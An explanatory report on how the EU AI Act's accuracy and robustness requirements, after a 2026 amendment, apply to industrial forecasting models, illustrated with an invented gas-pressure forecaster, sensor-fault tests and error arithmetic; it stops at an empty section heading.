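# Robustness requirements for AI in safety-critical industrial systems: the EU AI Act, its standards, and tests for forecasting models

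## Industrial forecasting models and the inputs that mislead them

An industrial forecasting model predicts future values of a measured quantity, such as pressure, temperature or electrical load, from recent measurements of that quantity and related ones. These measurements come from sensors, which sometimes fail. The process being measured also changes over the years, occasionally into a state that no earlier record contains. In both cases the model still produces forecasts, but they may be wrong.

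In the European Union, this problem falls under the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 15 of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 15* summarises, requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not set a test procedure or a numerical threshold for forecasting models.

### How a forecasting model works

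Sensors in a plant report at fixed intervals, and their readings form a table with one row for each moment and one column for each sensor. A forecasting model uses the most recent rows, called the window, to predict the next ones. In *Quantifying Robustness*, Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the next 30 time steps from the previous 90. For hourly electricity readings, this means forecasting 30 hours from nearly four days of data, and for a water treatment plant's one-second readings, 30 seconds from a minute and a half of data.

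A forecasting model learns from past records how to turn a window of readings into a forecast, instead of following a rule written by hand. Engineers cut the records into many windows for which the next readings are already known, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions come close to those readings. The engineers keep back a separate stretch of the record, the test data, to check how well the model predicts readings that were not used in training. Windmann and colleagues set aside 15 percent of each record for this purpose and dropped a thin strip of data at the boundaries so that nothing from the test period could leak into training.

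Electricity companies forecast load, the power that customers will draw, to schedule enough generation. One dataset in the same experiments contains the hourly consumption of 321 customers from 2012 to 2014, and another contains the load and oil temperature of transformers over two years. Maintenance departments forecast wear with models that use readings such as vibration and temperature to estimate a machine's remaining useful life, the running time left before it is likely to fail. A crew can then replace a bearing during a planned stop instead of after a breakdown.

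A soft sensor is a model that estimates a quantity too slow or too costly to measure directly. It usually estimates the present rather than the future, but it depends on the same stream of readings as a forecasting model. *A Text-Based Knowledge-Embedded Soft Sensing Modeling Approach for General Industrial Process Tasks* (2025) describes how soft sensors derive their estimates from variables that are easy to measure. In a chemical plant, the example in *KANS* (2025), these include pressure, flow rate, density and temperature. Biotechnology has a similar need, according to *Automated feature-region selection for soft-sensor development from spectral-like measurements* (2026), because advanced controllers can correct a process only if they have the concentrations of its ingredients and products in real time. Where a soft sensor's output feeds a controller, an error in one input can cause the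 controller to move a valve.

Neural networks often do these jobs well on recorded data, but industry has been slow to adopt them. Windmann and colleagues attribute this to doubts about their robustness.

### An invented example: the gas-pressure forecaster

A hypothetical gas distribution network, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, has 20 sensors that measure pressure, flow and temperature once a minute. A forecasting model takes in the last 90 minutes of readings, 1,800 numbers in all, and predicts the pressure at a critical point 30 minutes ahead. The network normally runs at about 4 bar. When the forecast goes above 5 bar, the control system lowers the pressure without waiting for an operator.

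This forecaster can predict too low or too high. If it predicts 4.2 bar and the pressure climbs to 5.3, the control system does not reduce the pressure, and pipes or customers' equipment may leak. If it predicts 5.3 bar when the pressure would have stayed at 4.2, the control system throttles the network unnecessarily, and burners downstream may go out. The system exists to prevent the first kind of failure, but the second can also cause harm.

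### Erroneous inputs and unforeseen inputs

Suppose one pressure sensor sticks at 4.1 bar while the pressure in the pipe rises, as it has on many earlier days. The reading is now an erroneous input because it no longer matches the physical world. Stuck readings, drift, noise and gaps are all sensor faults, which are errors in the measuring chain that leave the physical process unchanged. Researchers have catalogued such faults to inject into test data.

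Now suppose that all 20 sensors work correctly, but a new gas-fired power station joins the network and draws large volumes of gas at night, when demand had always been low. The readings are accurate, but nothing in the training data resembles this pattern, so the relationships the model learned may no longer hold. This is an unforeseen input. The change behind it is a distribution shift, a real change in the process or its surroundings that makes new data differ from the training data. The usual training method assumes that the statistical pattern of the data stays the same, but Windmann and colleagues point out that changing operating conditions and wear violate that assumption in most real plants.

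The two cases need different remedies. A stuck sensor does not change the correct forecast, and the other 19 sensors may still carry most of the information needed to make it. A good model, or a filter in front of it, can disregard the faulty channel. In the power station case, no channel is faulty, and the model needs to be retrained on new data. Until then, the operators need a warning that its forecasts have become unreliable.

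They also require different tests. A tester can simulate a stuck sensor by freezing one column of recorded data, running the model again and comparing the new forecast with the pressure that actually followed. Windmann and colleagues do this with most of the faults they test. They alter the model's inputs but not the values to be predicted, because the model is not meant to forecast a broken sensor's output. A demand pattern that has never occurred is much harder to test, because the record doesn't show its consequences. The tester has to simulate them, or wait for a real upheaval and study the data afterwards.

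In operation, it is not always easy to tell a sensor fault from a real change in conditions. A flat line at 4.1 bar, for example, can come from a broken sensor or a very quiet night. An attacker can also falsify readings, which the AI Act treats as a cybersecurity issue.

### Accuracy, robustness and a small calculation

Accuracy is how close a system's predictions come to the true values under normal conditions. Windmann and colleagues define robustness as the ability to "maintain reliable performance when encountering erroneous or unforeseen inputs". These include missing inputs and inputs unlike the system's training data.

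Mean squared error (MSE), a common measure of forecasting error, is the average of the squared differences between predicted and true values. A perfect forecast has an MSE of 0. The table gives four invented forecasts from the gas network, first with all sensors working and then with one sensor that sticks shortly before the fourth forecast.

| Forecast | True pressure (bar) | Predicted, all sensors working | Predicted, one sensor stuck |
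|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

With all sensors working, the errors are 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2 bar. Their squares are 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.04, which add up to 0.06, so the MSE is 0.06 / 4 = 0.015 bar squared. This MSE is the clean error, the forecasting error on undisturbed test data. Its square root, about 0.12 bar, is a better guide to the size of a typical error because it is in the same unit as the errors.

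The stuck sensor changes only the fourth error, from −0.2 to −0.4 bar. This raises its square from 0.04 to 0.16, the sum of squares to 0.18 and the MSE to 0.045. This new MSE is the fault-time error, which is the error on the same test data after a tester has injected a sensor fault into the inputs. The degradation ratio is the fault-time error divided by the clean error, here 0.045 / 0.015 = 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the fault did no harm.

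Neither figure is enough by itself. A "model" that ignores its sensors and always returns 4.1 bar also has an MSE of 0.015 on these four readings, and its degradation ratio is exactly 1 because no sensor fault can change its output. However, it would never trigger a pressure reduction. The four readings come from a calm period, so they cannot be used to detect that a model would be useless in an emergency. Good accuracy does not guarantee robustness either. Of the nine types of model that Windmann and colleagues compared, the one with the lowest average error on undisturbed data had the lowest robustness score.

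Another weakness of MSE is that squaring removes the sign of the error. A forecast that is 0.4 bar too low counts the same as one that is 0.4 bar too high, although the first may hide a dangerous rise in pressure and the second may only interrupt supply. Choosing a metric therefore involves deciding how much weight to give each harm.

### How EU product law works

In EU product law, legislators set broad essential requirements, and technical experts write standards that describe concrete ways to meet them. Ashton (2026), in *European product act*, dates the present framework to 2008, when the EU adopted a set of reference provisions for use across product laws. CEN-CENELEC, the two European standards bodies for general and electrical engineering, defend this division of work as practical because they review standards every five years and can adapt the technical detail without a new law.

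The AI Act follows this plan. Its strict requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, the classes of system that legislators singled out because they could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Whether the gas forecaster belongs to a high-risk class depends on definitions that the EU amended in 2026.

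Harmonised standards supply the technical detail. The European Commission's *Harmonised standards* defines one as a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or the telecommunications body ETSI develops at the Commission's request. Expert committees draft the text. Commission officials attend only as observers, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and an annex shows which clause of the standard covers which requirement of the Act. The last step is citation in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

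Once the standard is cited, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, so its system is treated as complying with the law unless someone shows otherwise. Use of the standard is voluntary, but a provider that chooses another technical solution must show that the solution satisfies the law. The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to the text of *Article 40* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If a future standard covered stuck sensors but not changes in demand, the gas company could follow every clause and would still have to show by other means that its forecaster copes with a new power station.

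Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements. Depending on the case, the provider or an outside body carries out the assessment and has to decide whether a degradation ratio of 3 is good enough.

All this works only if the standards are ready in time, and a standard takes six years on average, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes that it expects to cut this to four years, but Parliament and Council have yet to examine them. Some product laws let the Commission adopt common specifications itself when the standards bodies do not deliver the standards. Ashton notes that industry has resisted wider use of these specifications.

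The AI Act has run into this difficulty. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard, on quality management. Partly because of the delay, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

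### Laws, standards and reports

Documents on AI robustness carry similar titles and numbers but differ a great deal in legal weight.

| Document | Who issues it | Effect in the EU | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | European Parliament and Council | Companies must comply | The AI Act |
| Harmonised standard | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, at the Commission's request | Voluntary; gives a presumption of conformity once the Official Journal cites it | The standard on quality management for AI providers |
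| International standard | Worldwide bodies such as ISO and IEC | Voluntary; no presumption of conformity by itself | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation |
| Technical report | The same worldwide bodies | Information only | ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, on the robustness of neural networks |

European bodies can adopt an international standard, which may then become a harmonised one, but the fit is often poor. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's in-house research centre, observes that international work on AI tends to protect the aims of the organisation using the system, whereas the Act protects the people the system might harm. Technical reports are even further from harmonised standards. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, describes them as documents that inform and do not specify requirements, and the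 JRC brief rules out any presumption of conformity for texts that contain only guidance. If the supplier of the gas forecaster advertises a test "in line with ISO/IEC TR 24029-1", the buyer learns something about the test method but not whether the forecaster complies with the Act.

Even a finished harmonised standard may not set a numerical threshold for robustness. According to the JRC brief, standards probably cannot prescribe how to measure robustness for every AI system, and are expected instead to help providers define suitable metrics and test conditions. It is therefore still unclear what the gas company, or any other provider of an industrial forecaster under the Act, must test. The tests could cover one stuck sensor or five, faults lasting ten minutes or ten hours, and a hard winter or a new power station. It is also unclear whether to measure the result by MSE, by a degradation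 ratio or by the number of dangerous pressures that the forecaster misses, and whether the legislators, a standards committee, an outside assessor or the company itself sets the pass mark.

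## Which industrial forecasting systems the AI Act covers after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act's robustness requirement applies only to high-risk systems, so a company must first classify its forecasting model to know whether the requirement applies. Article 6 contains the classification rules. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council changed these rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation also postponed the high-risk rules. It amended the definition of a safety component, and the Act no longer applies directly to machinery.

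### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6(1) deals with products covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, which include laws on lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the law also requires an outside body to assess the product. The amendment specified in Article 6(1c) that an outside assessment does not count if it is required solely because of other risks, such as radio interference.

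Article 6(2) classifies AI systems as high-risk based on the uses listed in Annex III, which span eight areas. The area most relevant to industrial forecasting is critical infrastructure (point 2). It covers AI systems that providers intend as safety components in managing road traffic, in running critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying electricity, gas, heat or water. According to Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, these systems are included because their failure could endanger life and health "at large scale".

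The European Commission set out its reading of both routes in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not final, and the Commission still labels them a draft on the *Critical Infrastructure* page of its help desk for the Act. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance-software vendor, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, mentions no formal timetable.

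Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably follow them. The draft predates the July amendment and still contains the old definition of a safety component. Where the draft conflicts with the amendment, the regulation in the Official Journal prevails.

The European Commission defines the boundaries of infrastructure sector by sector. Gas supply includes production, storage, transmission and distribution, but not oil. Electricity supply excludes hydrogen and the nuclear-specific parts of a nuclear power station. The list of uses in Annex III is exhaustive, so a forecasting model in a steelworks or a chemical plant does not fall under point 2, however dangerous the plant is.

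The Commission considers an infrastructure system high-risk only if its user is an organisation that a member state has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on protecting essential services. Point 2 does not contain this condition. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, concludes that the same AI system is not high-risk when an operator without this status uses it. A supplier may not know its customer's status, which can be confidential. The Commission says the supplier can meet the high-risk rules anyway, or the customer can require compliance in the contract without giving a reason.

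### The old and new definitions of a safety component

Both routes depend on the term "safety component", which Article 3(14) defines. The amendment left most of the definition unchanged and added two rules to Article 6.

| Element | Before the amendment | Since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Protective purpose, Article 3(14) | A component that fulfils a safety function, a term the Act did not define | The same, but a safety function now means that the component's "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property |
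| Consequence of failure, Article 3(14) | A component whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property | Unchanged |
| Efficiency and convenience, Article 6(1a) | No rule | A system is not a safety component if its only use is for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control |
| Limit on that exclusion, Article 6(1b) | No rule | A system is a safety component, despite Article 6(1a), if its failure or malfunction "would endanger health and safety" |

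According to Recital 7 of the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council feared that the old definition would make more systems high-risk than the dangers justified. They therefore made the safety function depend on the purpose the provider gives the system, and excluded systems meant solely for uses such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. A system does not have a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product.

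The instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation together determine that purpose, so the provider cannot choose it with a disclaimer. If the terms of service exclude high-risk uses but the brochure promotes them, the European Commission would still treat the system as high-risk.

Under Article 6(1b), a forecasting model sold to save energy counts as a safety component if its malfunction would endanger people, even though safety is not its intended purpose. Recital 7 might suggest otherwise when read alone, but its exclusions concern the safety function, not the consequences of failure. A recital could not override an article in any case.

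The European Commission gives an example that holds under both versions of the law. An AI system that adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance to save fuel is a safety component if its design allows a malfunction to release carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. A system that only plans heating times around the household's habits is not a safety component, because its failure leads only to discomfort or a higher bill.

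The Commission's concept of failure includes the problems that robustness tests are meant to detect. It covers false alarms, missed alarms, drifting performance and late outputs, and the cause may lie outside the system, such as an unforeseen data format. A pressure forecast made wrong by a stuck sensor would count. However, the danger must be more than theoretical, and a purely financial loss or a minor drop in service is not enough.

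Article 3(14) covers danger to property as well as people, while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. An efficiency tool whose failure could destroy an unattended transformer but hurt nobody is therefore probably not a safety component.

The other uncertainty affects infrastructure. In that part of its draft, the European Commission accepts a system as a safety component "only if" it performs one of six functions that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. The draft has no category for systems that are dangerous only when they fail. The Commission can cite the wording of Annex III, which requires that the system be "intended to be used" as a safety component. But Article 6(1a) applies to the whole Act, including Annex III, and Article 6(1b) must apply wherever the rule it limits applies. The amended law therefore favours including these systems, although a provider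 can cite the draft to argue for exclusion until the Commission revises it or a court decides.

This difference also explains why two law firms describe the same draft in opposite terms. SRD Rechtsanwälte concludes that it significantly broadens the high-risk class, partly because an ordinary product function can count as a safety component because of what would happen if it failed. McCann FitzGerald, which discusses only infrastructure, describes the route into the class as narrow.

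### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

A system with a use in Annex III can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3). This exemption does not extend to the product route. It is open to a system that does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment
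- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make

The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must document the decision before it sells the system or puts it into service, and must register the system in an EU database. The July amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies, though this rule rarely affects systems that forecast pressures and temperatures.

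The European Commission reads the fourth exemption, for preparatory tasks, narrowly. Forecasting suppliers may want to rely on it because a forecast usually comes before a decision. General background information can count as preparatory, but a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case at hand cannot. The Commission also treats connected components as one system when their joint output shapes a decision, so the gas company could not exempt its forecaster by arguing that the decision is made in the valve controller. McCann FitzGerald expects Article 6(3) to be of little use for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a network does more than any of the exempt tasks.

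The Commission states as a general principle that adding a person who approves each output does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. Several of its infrastructure examples are hard to reconcile with this principle. For example, it places a system that predicts power cuts and warns the grid control centre outside the high-risk class, partly because the operator, not the system, takes action.

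### Machinery moves to Section B

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as lifts and pressure equipment, alongside the product law. Only a few provisions of the Act apply to products in Section B, which include vehicles and aircraft, and Article 15 on robustness is not one of them. Comparable AI requirements apply to Section B products only once the EU writes those requirements into each sector's laws.

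Until July 2026, machinery was in Section A. The European Parliament and Council then removed it and added the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines, to Section B. An AI safety component in a machine can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but Article 15 no longer applies directly to its provider.

To close the gap, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements. It will use delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers from the legislators. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, and its duties on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They are due to apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within two months and can extend that period by another two.

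Until separate machinery standards on AI exist, a machine's AI system that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards will also be presumed to conform with the new machinery requirements.

### Dates of application

The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. It postponed the high-risk rules as follows.

| Type of system | Original date | Date since the amendment |
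|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |

Systems on the market or in service before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Commission's draft still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for these systems, but the text in the Official Journal ties it to the new dates. According to recital 39, if one unit was lawfully sold before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same.

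If the gas company puts its forecaster into service in November 2027, it can therefore keep using it after 2 December without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

### The gas-pressure forecaster

The gas company's forecaster triggers pressure reductions to prevent harm, so it is a safety component under the amended definition. If the company described it as a tool for efficient pressure control, Article 6(1b) would lead to the same result, because a missed rise in pressure could cause a leak.

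Point 2 of Annex III covers gas distribution. None of the exemptions in Article 6(3) applies, because the forecast triggers a physical action. Assuming the Commission's condition is correct, the forecasting system is high-risk if the network operator has critical status.

A backup could complicate this, such as mechanical relief valves that open at 5.5 bar whatever the forecast. The European Commission wants assessors to consider whether an independent system could prevent the harm. Its only example for gas is a tool that predicts the maintenance needs of pipelines, which it says is not high-risk because the existing safety systems work independently. But unlike the forecaster, that tool does not control any safety function. A closer comparison is the Commission's example of an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network, which is high-risk. The relief valves would weaken an argument based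 on the consequences of failure, but the forecaster would still have a protective purpose.

The forecaster would also be high-risk under the product route in Annex I if a manufacturer built it into a pressure-control device as a safety component and pressure-equipment law required an outside assessment of that device.

### Load forecasters for trading and for grid stability

An AI system that forecasts tomorrow's demand so that an electricity supplier can decide how much power to buy is not high-risk. The supplier does not use the forecast to protect anyone, and if the forecast is wrong, the supplier pays more for power at short notice. Purely financial loss does not count as endangerment. The European Commission also places demand forecasts for optimising the grid outside the high-risk class when other systems handle the core safety functions.

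This can change if a customer uses the model for a new purpose. Suppose a grid operator buys the trading forecaster and connects it to equipment that disconnects districts during a shortage. The operator takes on the provider's duties under Article 25 because it has changed the intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Since the July amendment, the original supplier must tell the operator about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing, unless the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn the model into a high-risk system.

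A load forecaster that helps to keep the grid stable is harder to classify. One of the European Commission's examples is a model that forecasts grid imbalances at 15-minute intervals under human supervision. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but it sees no direct link between the system and potential harm, so it does not classify the model as high-risk. It does classify a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. Both systems inform a human operator, and the draft does not clearly explain why only one is high-risk.

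Under the draft, a stability forecaster that only advises an operator is probably outside the high-risk class. The amended Act makes this less certain, because the test in Article 6(1b) is whether a failure would endanger health and safety, without the word "directly". A blackout can endanger patients who depend on electrical equipment at home. If the forecast itself triggers customer disconnections to prevent a grid collapse, the system has a protective function and is high-risk when a critical operator uses it.

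### A predictor of machine wear

Whether a model that predicts wear is a safety component depends on the part, the machine and the other safeguards. If a model predicts when a conveyor bearing will need replacing, and a broken bearing would only stop production, Article 6(1a) excludes it because it serves efficiency. A model that monitors the brake of a press that could crush a worker's hand is a safety component. The European Commission counts wear detection as a safety function when failure of the worn part may harm people or property.

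Under the product route, a safety component is high-risk only if the machine, or the AI system as a product in its own right, requires an outside assessment. If it does, the press model is high-risk, but its robustness requirement will come from the Machinery Regulation's delegated acts because machinery is now in Section B. If the same algorithm monitored the ropes of a passenger lift that requires an outside assessment, Article 15 would apply directly, because lifts remain in Section A.

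For infrastructure, the Commission's general list includes systems that detect a need for maintenance which, if neglected, may directly threaten the infrastructure and the people near it, but its examples exclude predictive maintenance for gas pipelines and for roads. In both examples, the Commission relies on other safeguards being present. A provider that wants to stay outside the class should therefore be able to show that an independent safeguard, such as an automatic shutdown, still works when the wear forecast is wrong.

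### A pharmaceutical soft sensor

A drug manufacturer may use a soft sensor to estimate the concentration of an ingredient in a fermentation tank. The paper that proposed the Industrial AI Robustness Card, a format for documenting robustness tests, calls such a system very likely high-risk under Annex III, but the text of the annex does not support this.

None of the eight areas in Annex III covers the manufacture of medicines. Point 2 is limited to digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, so even a drug manufacturer with critical status would fall outside it. Point 5 concerns essential services, but it covers only decisions about people, such as whether someone receives a public benefit, a loan or an ambulance.

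The soft sensor might be a safety component under Article 6(1b), because a wrong concentration could spoil a batch and, if later checks missed the error, the medicine could harm patients. The case for a high-risk classification presumably rests on this danger. But a safety component is high-risk only if it also belongs to a use in Annex III or to a product under Annex I that requires an outside assessment. Annex I covers medical devices but not medicines.

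The soft sensor could also be high-risk under Annex I if, as well as estimating concentration, it prevented dangerous pressure in the tank, and pressure-equipment law required an outside assessment of the tank. The AI Act's robustness requirement does not apply to an ordinary concentration estimate, but the manufacturer must still meet the rules on making medicines.

### Who assesses a high-risk system

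Under Article 43(2), providers assess systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III themselves, through a procedure called internal control. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can involve an outside body in the assessment. If the gas company developed its own forecaster, it would therefore decide for itself whether a degradation ratio of 3 is acceptable. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, could challenge the decision later.

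For products in Section A of Annex I, the amended Article 43(3) adds the AI requirements to the assessment that the product law already requires. It also requires an assessment of the provider's quality management system. Outside bodies already authorised under a product law may check compliance with the AI requirements if they meet conditions on independence and competence, but they must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If a system falls under both Section A and Annex III, the provider follows the product law's procedure.

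Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council kept this option and clarified that a high-risk AI component does not by itself require an outside assessment. However, the manufacturer must have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The only harmonised standard that the European Parliamentary Research Service listed in October 2026 concerns quality management. Unless the missing standards or common specifications are available before August 2028, manufacturers will be unable to use this option.

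### Arguments about the amendment

The European Parliament and Council justify the changes partly on the grounds that standards, national authorities and assessment bodies were late. In recital 2 they conclude that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. A company that had to comply in August 2026 would have had to design its own robustness tests, and a later standard might have required different ones.

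They also object to double regulation, because a manufacturer of an AI-equipped machine would have had to satisfy both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. Recital 42 warns of overlaps between the two. However, recital 37 of the same regulation describes the AI Act's requirements as adding to product law without duplicating it, and lists poor robustness among the risks specific to AI. On this view, machine manufacturers had to comply with two laws, but the laws did not impose the same requirements.

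One argument against the changes is that workers, whose interests trade unions represent, must wait longer for the AI requirements to cover the machines they work beside. Machines that manufacturers introduce during the delay can also stay in use afterwards without meeting those requirements. Existing machinery law still protects workers in the meantime.

The new definition gives less reason for concern than recital 7 suggests, because Article 6(1b) keeps dangerous efficiency tools in the high-risk class. The transfer of machinery is a larger change. Under recital 42, the level of protection is to be consistent with the AI Act, but this depends on delegated acts that the Commission has yet to adopt. If those acts are late, the amending regulation does not provide for Article 15 to apply to machines.

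## What Article 15 and its companion articles require

A provider of a high-risk forecasting model must meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in five paragraphs. It describes the result a system must achieve, while most of the duties to test for that result, record it and keep checking it are in other articles. The July 2026 amendment left the wording of Article 15 unchanged, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

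### Accuracy and consistent performance

Under Article 15(1), a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in all three respects throughout its lifecycle. The Act defines neither accuracy nor robustness. Under Article 8(1), what is appropriate depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, which roughly means the methods competent developers use at the time. Recital 74 of the preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, contains the same two criteria.

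Because of the first criterion, the same model can be good enough in one place but not in another. The gas forecaster's typical error is about 0.12 bar. Its network runs at about 4 bar and the control system intervenes at 5 bar, so an error of that size leaves a wide margin. In a network that normally runs at 4.9 bar with the same limit, the error would be larger than the 0.1 bar margin.

Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use. The gas company could declare an MSE of 0.015 bar squared and describe the test data. Article 15(2) leaves the method of measurement to benchmarks, whose development the Commission must encourage.

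### Errors, faults and unexpected situations

Article 15(4), the main rule on robustness, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings, according to the text on the European Commission's help desk. A stuck pressure sensor is therefore covered whether it belongs to the AI system or only supplies it with data. An inconsistency could be two sensors on the same pipe reading 4.1 and 5.0 bar at the same moment.

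The new gas-fired power station fits this wording less well. All the sensors work and nobody has made a mistake, but demand no longer follows the pattern in the training data. In the preamble, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75* does cover this case, because it lists "unexpected situations" alongside errors, faults and inconsistencies as limitations that a system should withstand. A recital helps to interpret an article but is not binding by itself, so a provider could argue that paragraph 4 covers only malfunctions.

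That argument would not help the gas company much. A forecaster whose error triples when a large customer joins the network fails paragraph 1's requirement of consistent performance. Article 9(2) also obliges the provider to identify reasonably foreseeable risks. The arrival of a power station is foreseeable, even if the model does not predict it, because the network operator connects the station.

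Providers must take technical and organisational measures against these problems. Article 15(4) mentions redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as an optional measure. For the gas forecaster, this could mean a second sensor at the critical point, or a simple backup formula that takes over when the neural network's inputs look wrong. The same paragraph also regulates feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale.

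Mishcon de Reya's reproduction of Recital 75 describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when certain anomalies occur or when the system leaves "certain predetermined boundaries". The provider has to set these boundaries. The gas company might choose the highest hourly demand in its training data and switch the forecaster off when demand exceeds it.

Switching off the forecaster is safe only if something else protects the network. Otherwise, nothing would lower the pressure ahead of a dangerous rise, and shutting off the gas would put out burners. A workable plan would switch to a fixed, cautious pressure setting and alert an operator. The company would also have to test this switch, because it may fail to trigger or trigger needlessly every cold morning.

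### Accidents and attacks

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The listed attacks include corrupting the training data, tampering with pre-trained components and feeding the model inputs designed to cause errors.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the most detailed analysis of the boundary between the two paragraphs. It assigns unintentional threats to robustness and intentional ones to cybersecurity. EU documents have not always made this division. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds placed resistance to attack under technical robustness, and recital 27 of the Act still does. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 also counts accidental events as cyberthreats. Because a certificate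 under that law can serve as evidence of compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, Nolte and colleagues warn that the two definitions may conflict.

Paragraph 4 of Article 15 applies if corrosion freezes a pressure reading at 4.1 bar, and paragraph 5 applies if an intruder freezes it. The forecaster receives the same numbers in both cases, but one test may not cover both accidents and attacks, because an attacker chooses which faults to cause.

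Suppose a tester freezes each of the 20 sensors in turn. The degradation ratio is 1.1 for 19 of them and 9 for the sensor nearest the critical point. If all sensors are equally likely to stick, the average ratio is (19 × 1.1 + 9) / 20, or about 1.5. But an intruder who knows the network would pick the sensor with a ratio of 9. The intruder could also alter several readings together so that the forecast stays just below 5 bar, a combination that random faults would almost never produce. Fault tests estimate how the system copes with likely failures, so testing for attacks requires a separate search for the most harmful input.

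An attack test also cannot replace a fault test. Attack tests often limit the tester to changes that a person would hardly notice, whereas a dead sensor's reading may drop from 4 bar to zero in a minute. Attackers also adapt to new defences, so a good attack test result can become outdated even if the system stays the same.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares two medical studies that show the same split between deliberate attacks and changes in data. Both used convolutional neural networks, a type of model suited to images, to detect disease. The kidney cancer study subjected its model to six attack methods at three strengths each. The tuberculosis study trained its model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both measured how well the model separated positive from negative cases before and after the change, but the result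 of one test could not replace the result of the other.

The law also lets providers prove cybersecurity separately. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 77*, a product that meets the essential requirements of the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Act's robustness and accuracy requirements still apply. Recital 19 of the amending regulation, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, confirms this and limits it to what the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers. The gas company could use such a declaration to show that intruders cannot easily reach its sensors, but not to show that the forecaster tolerates a broken sensor.

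### The duty to test

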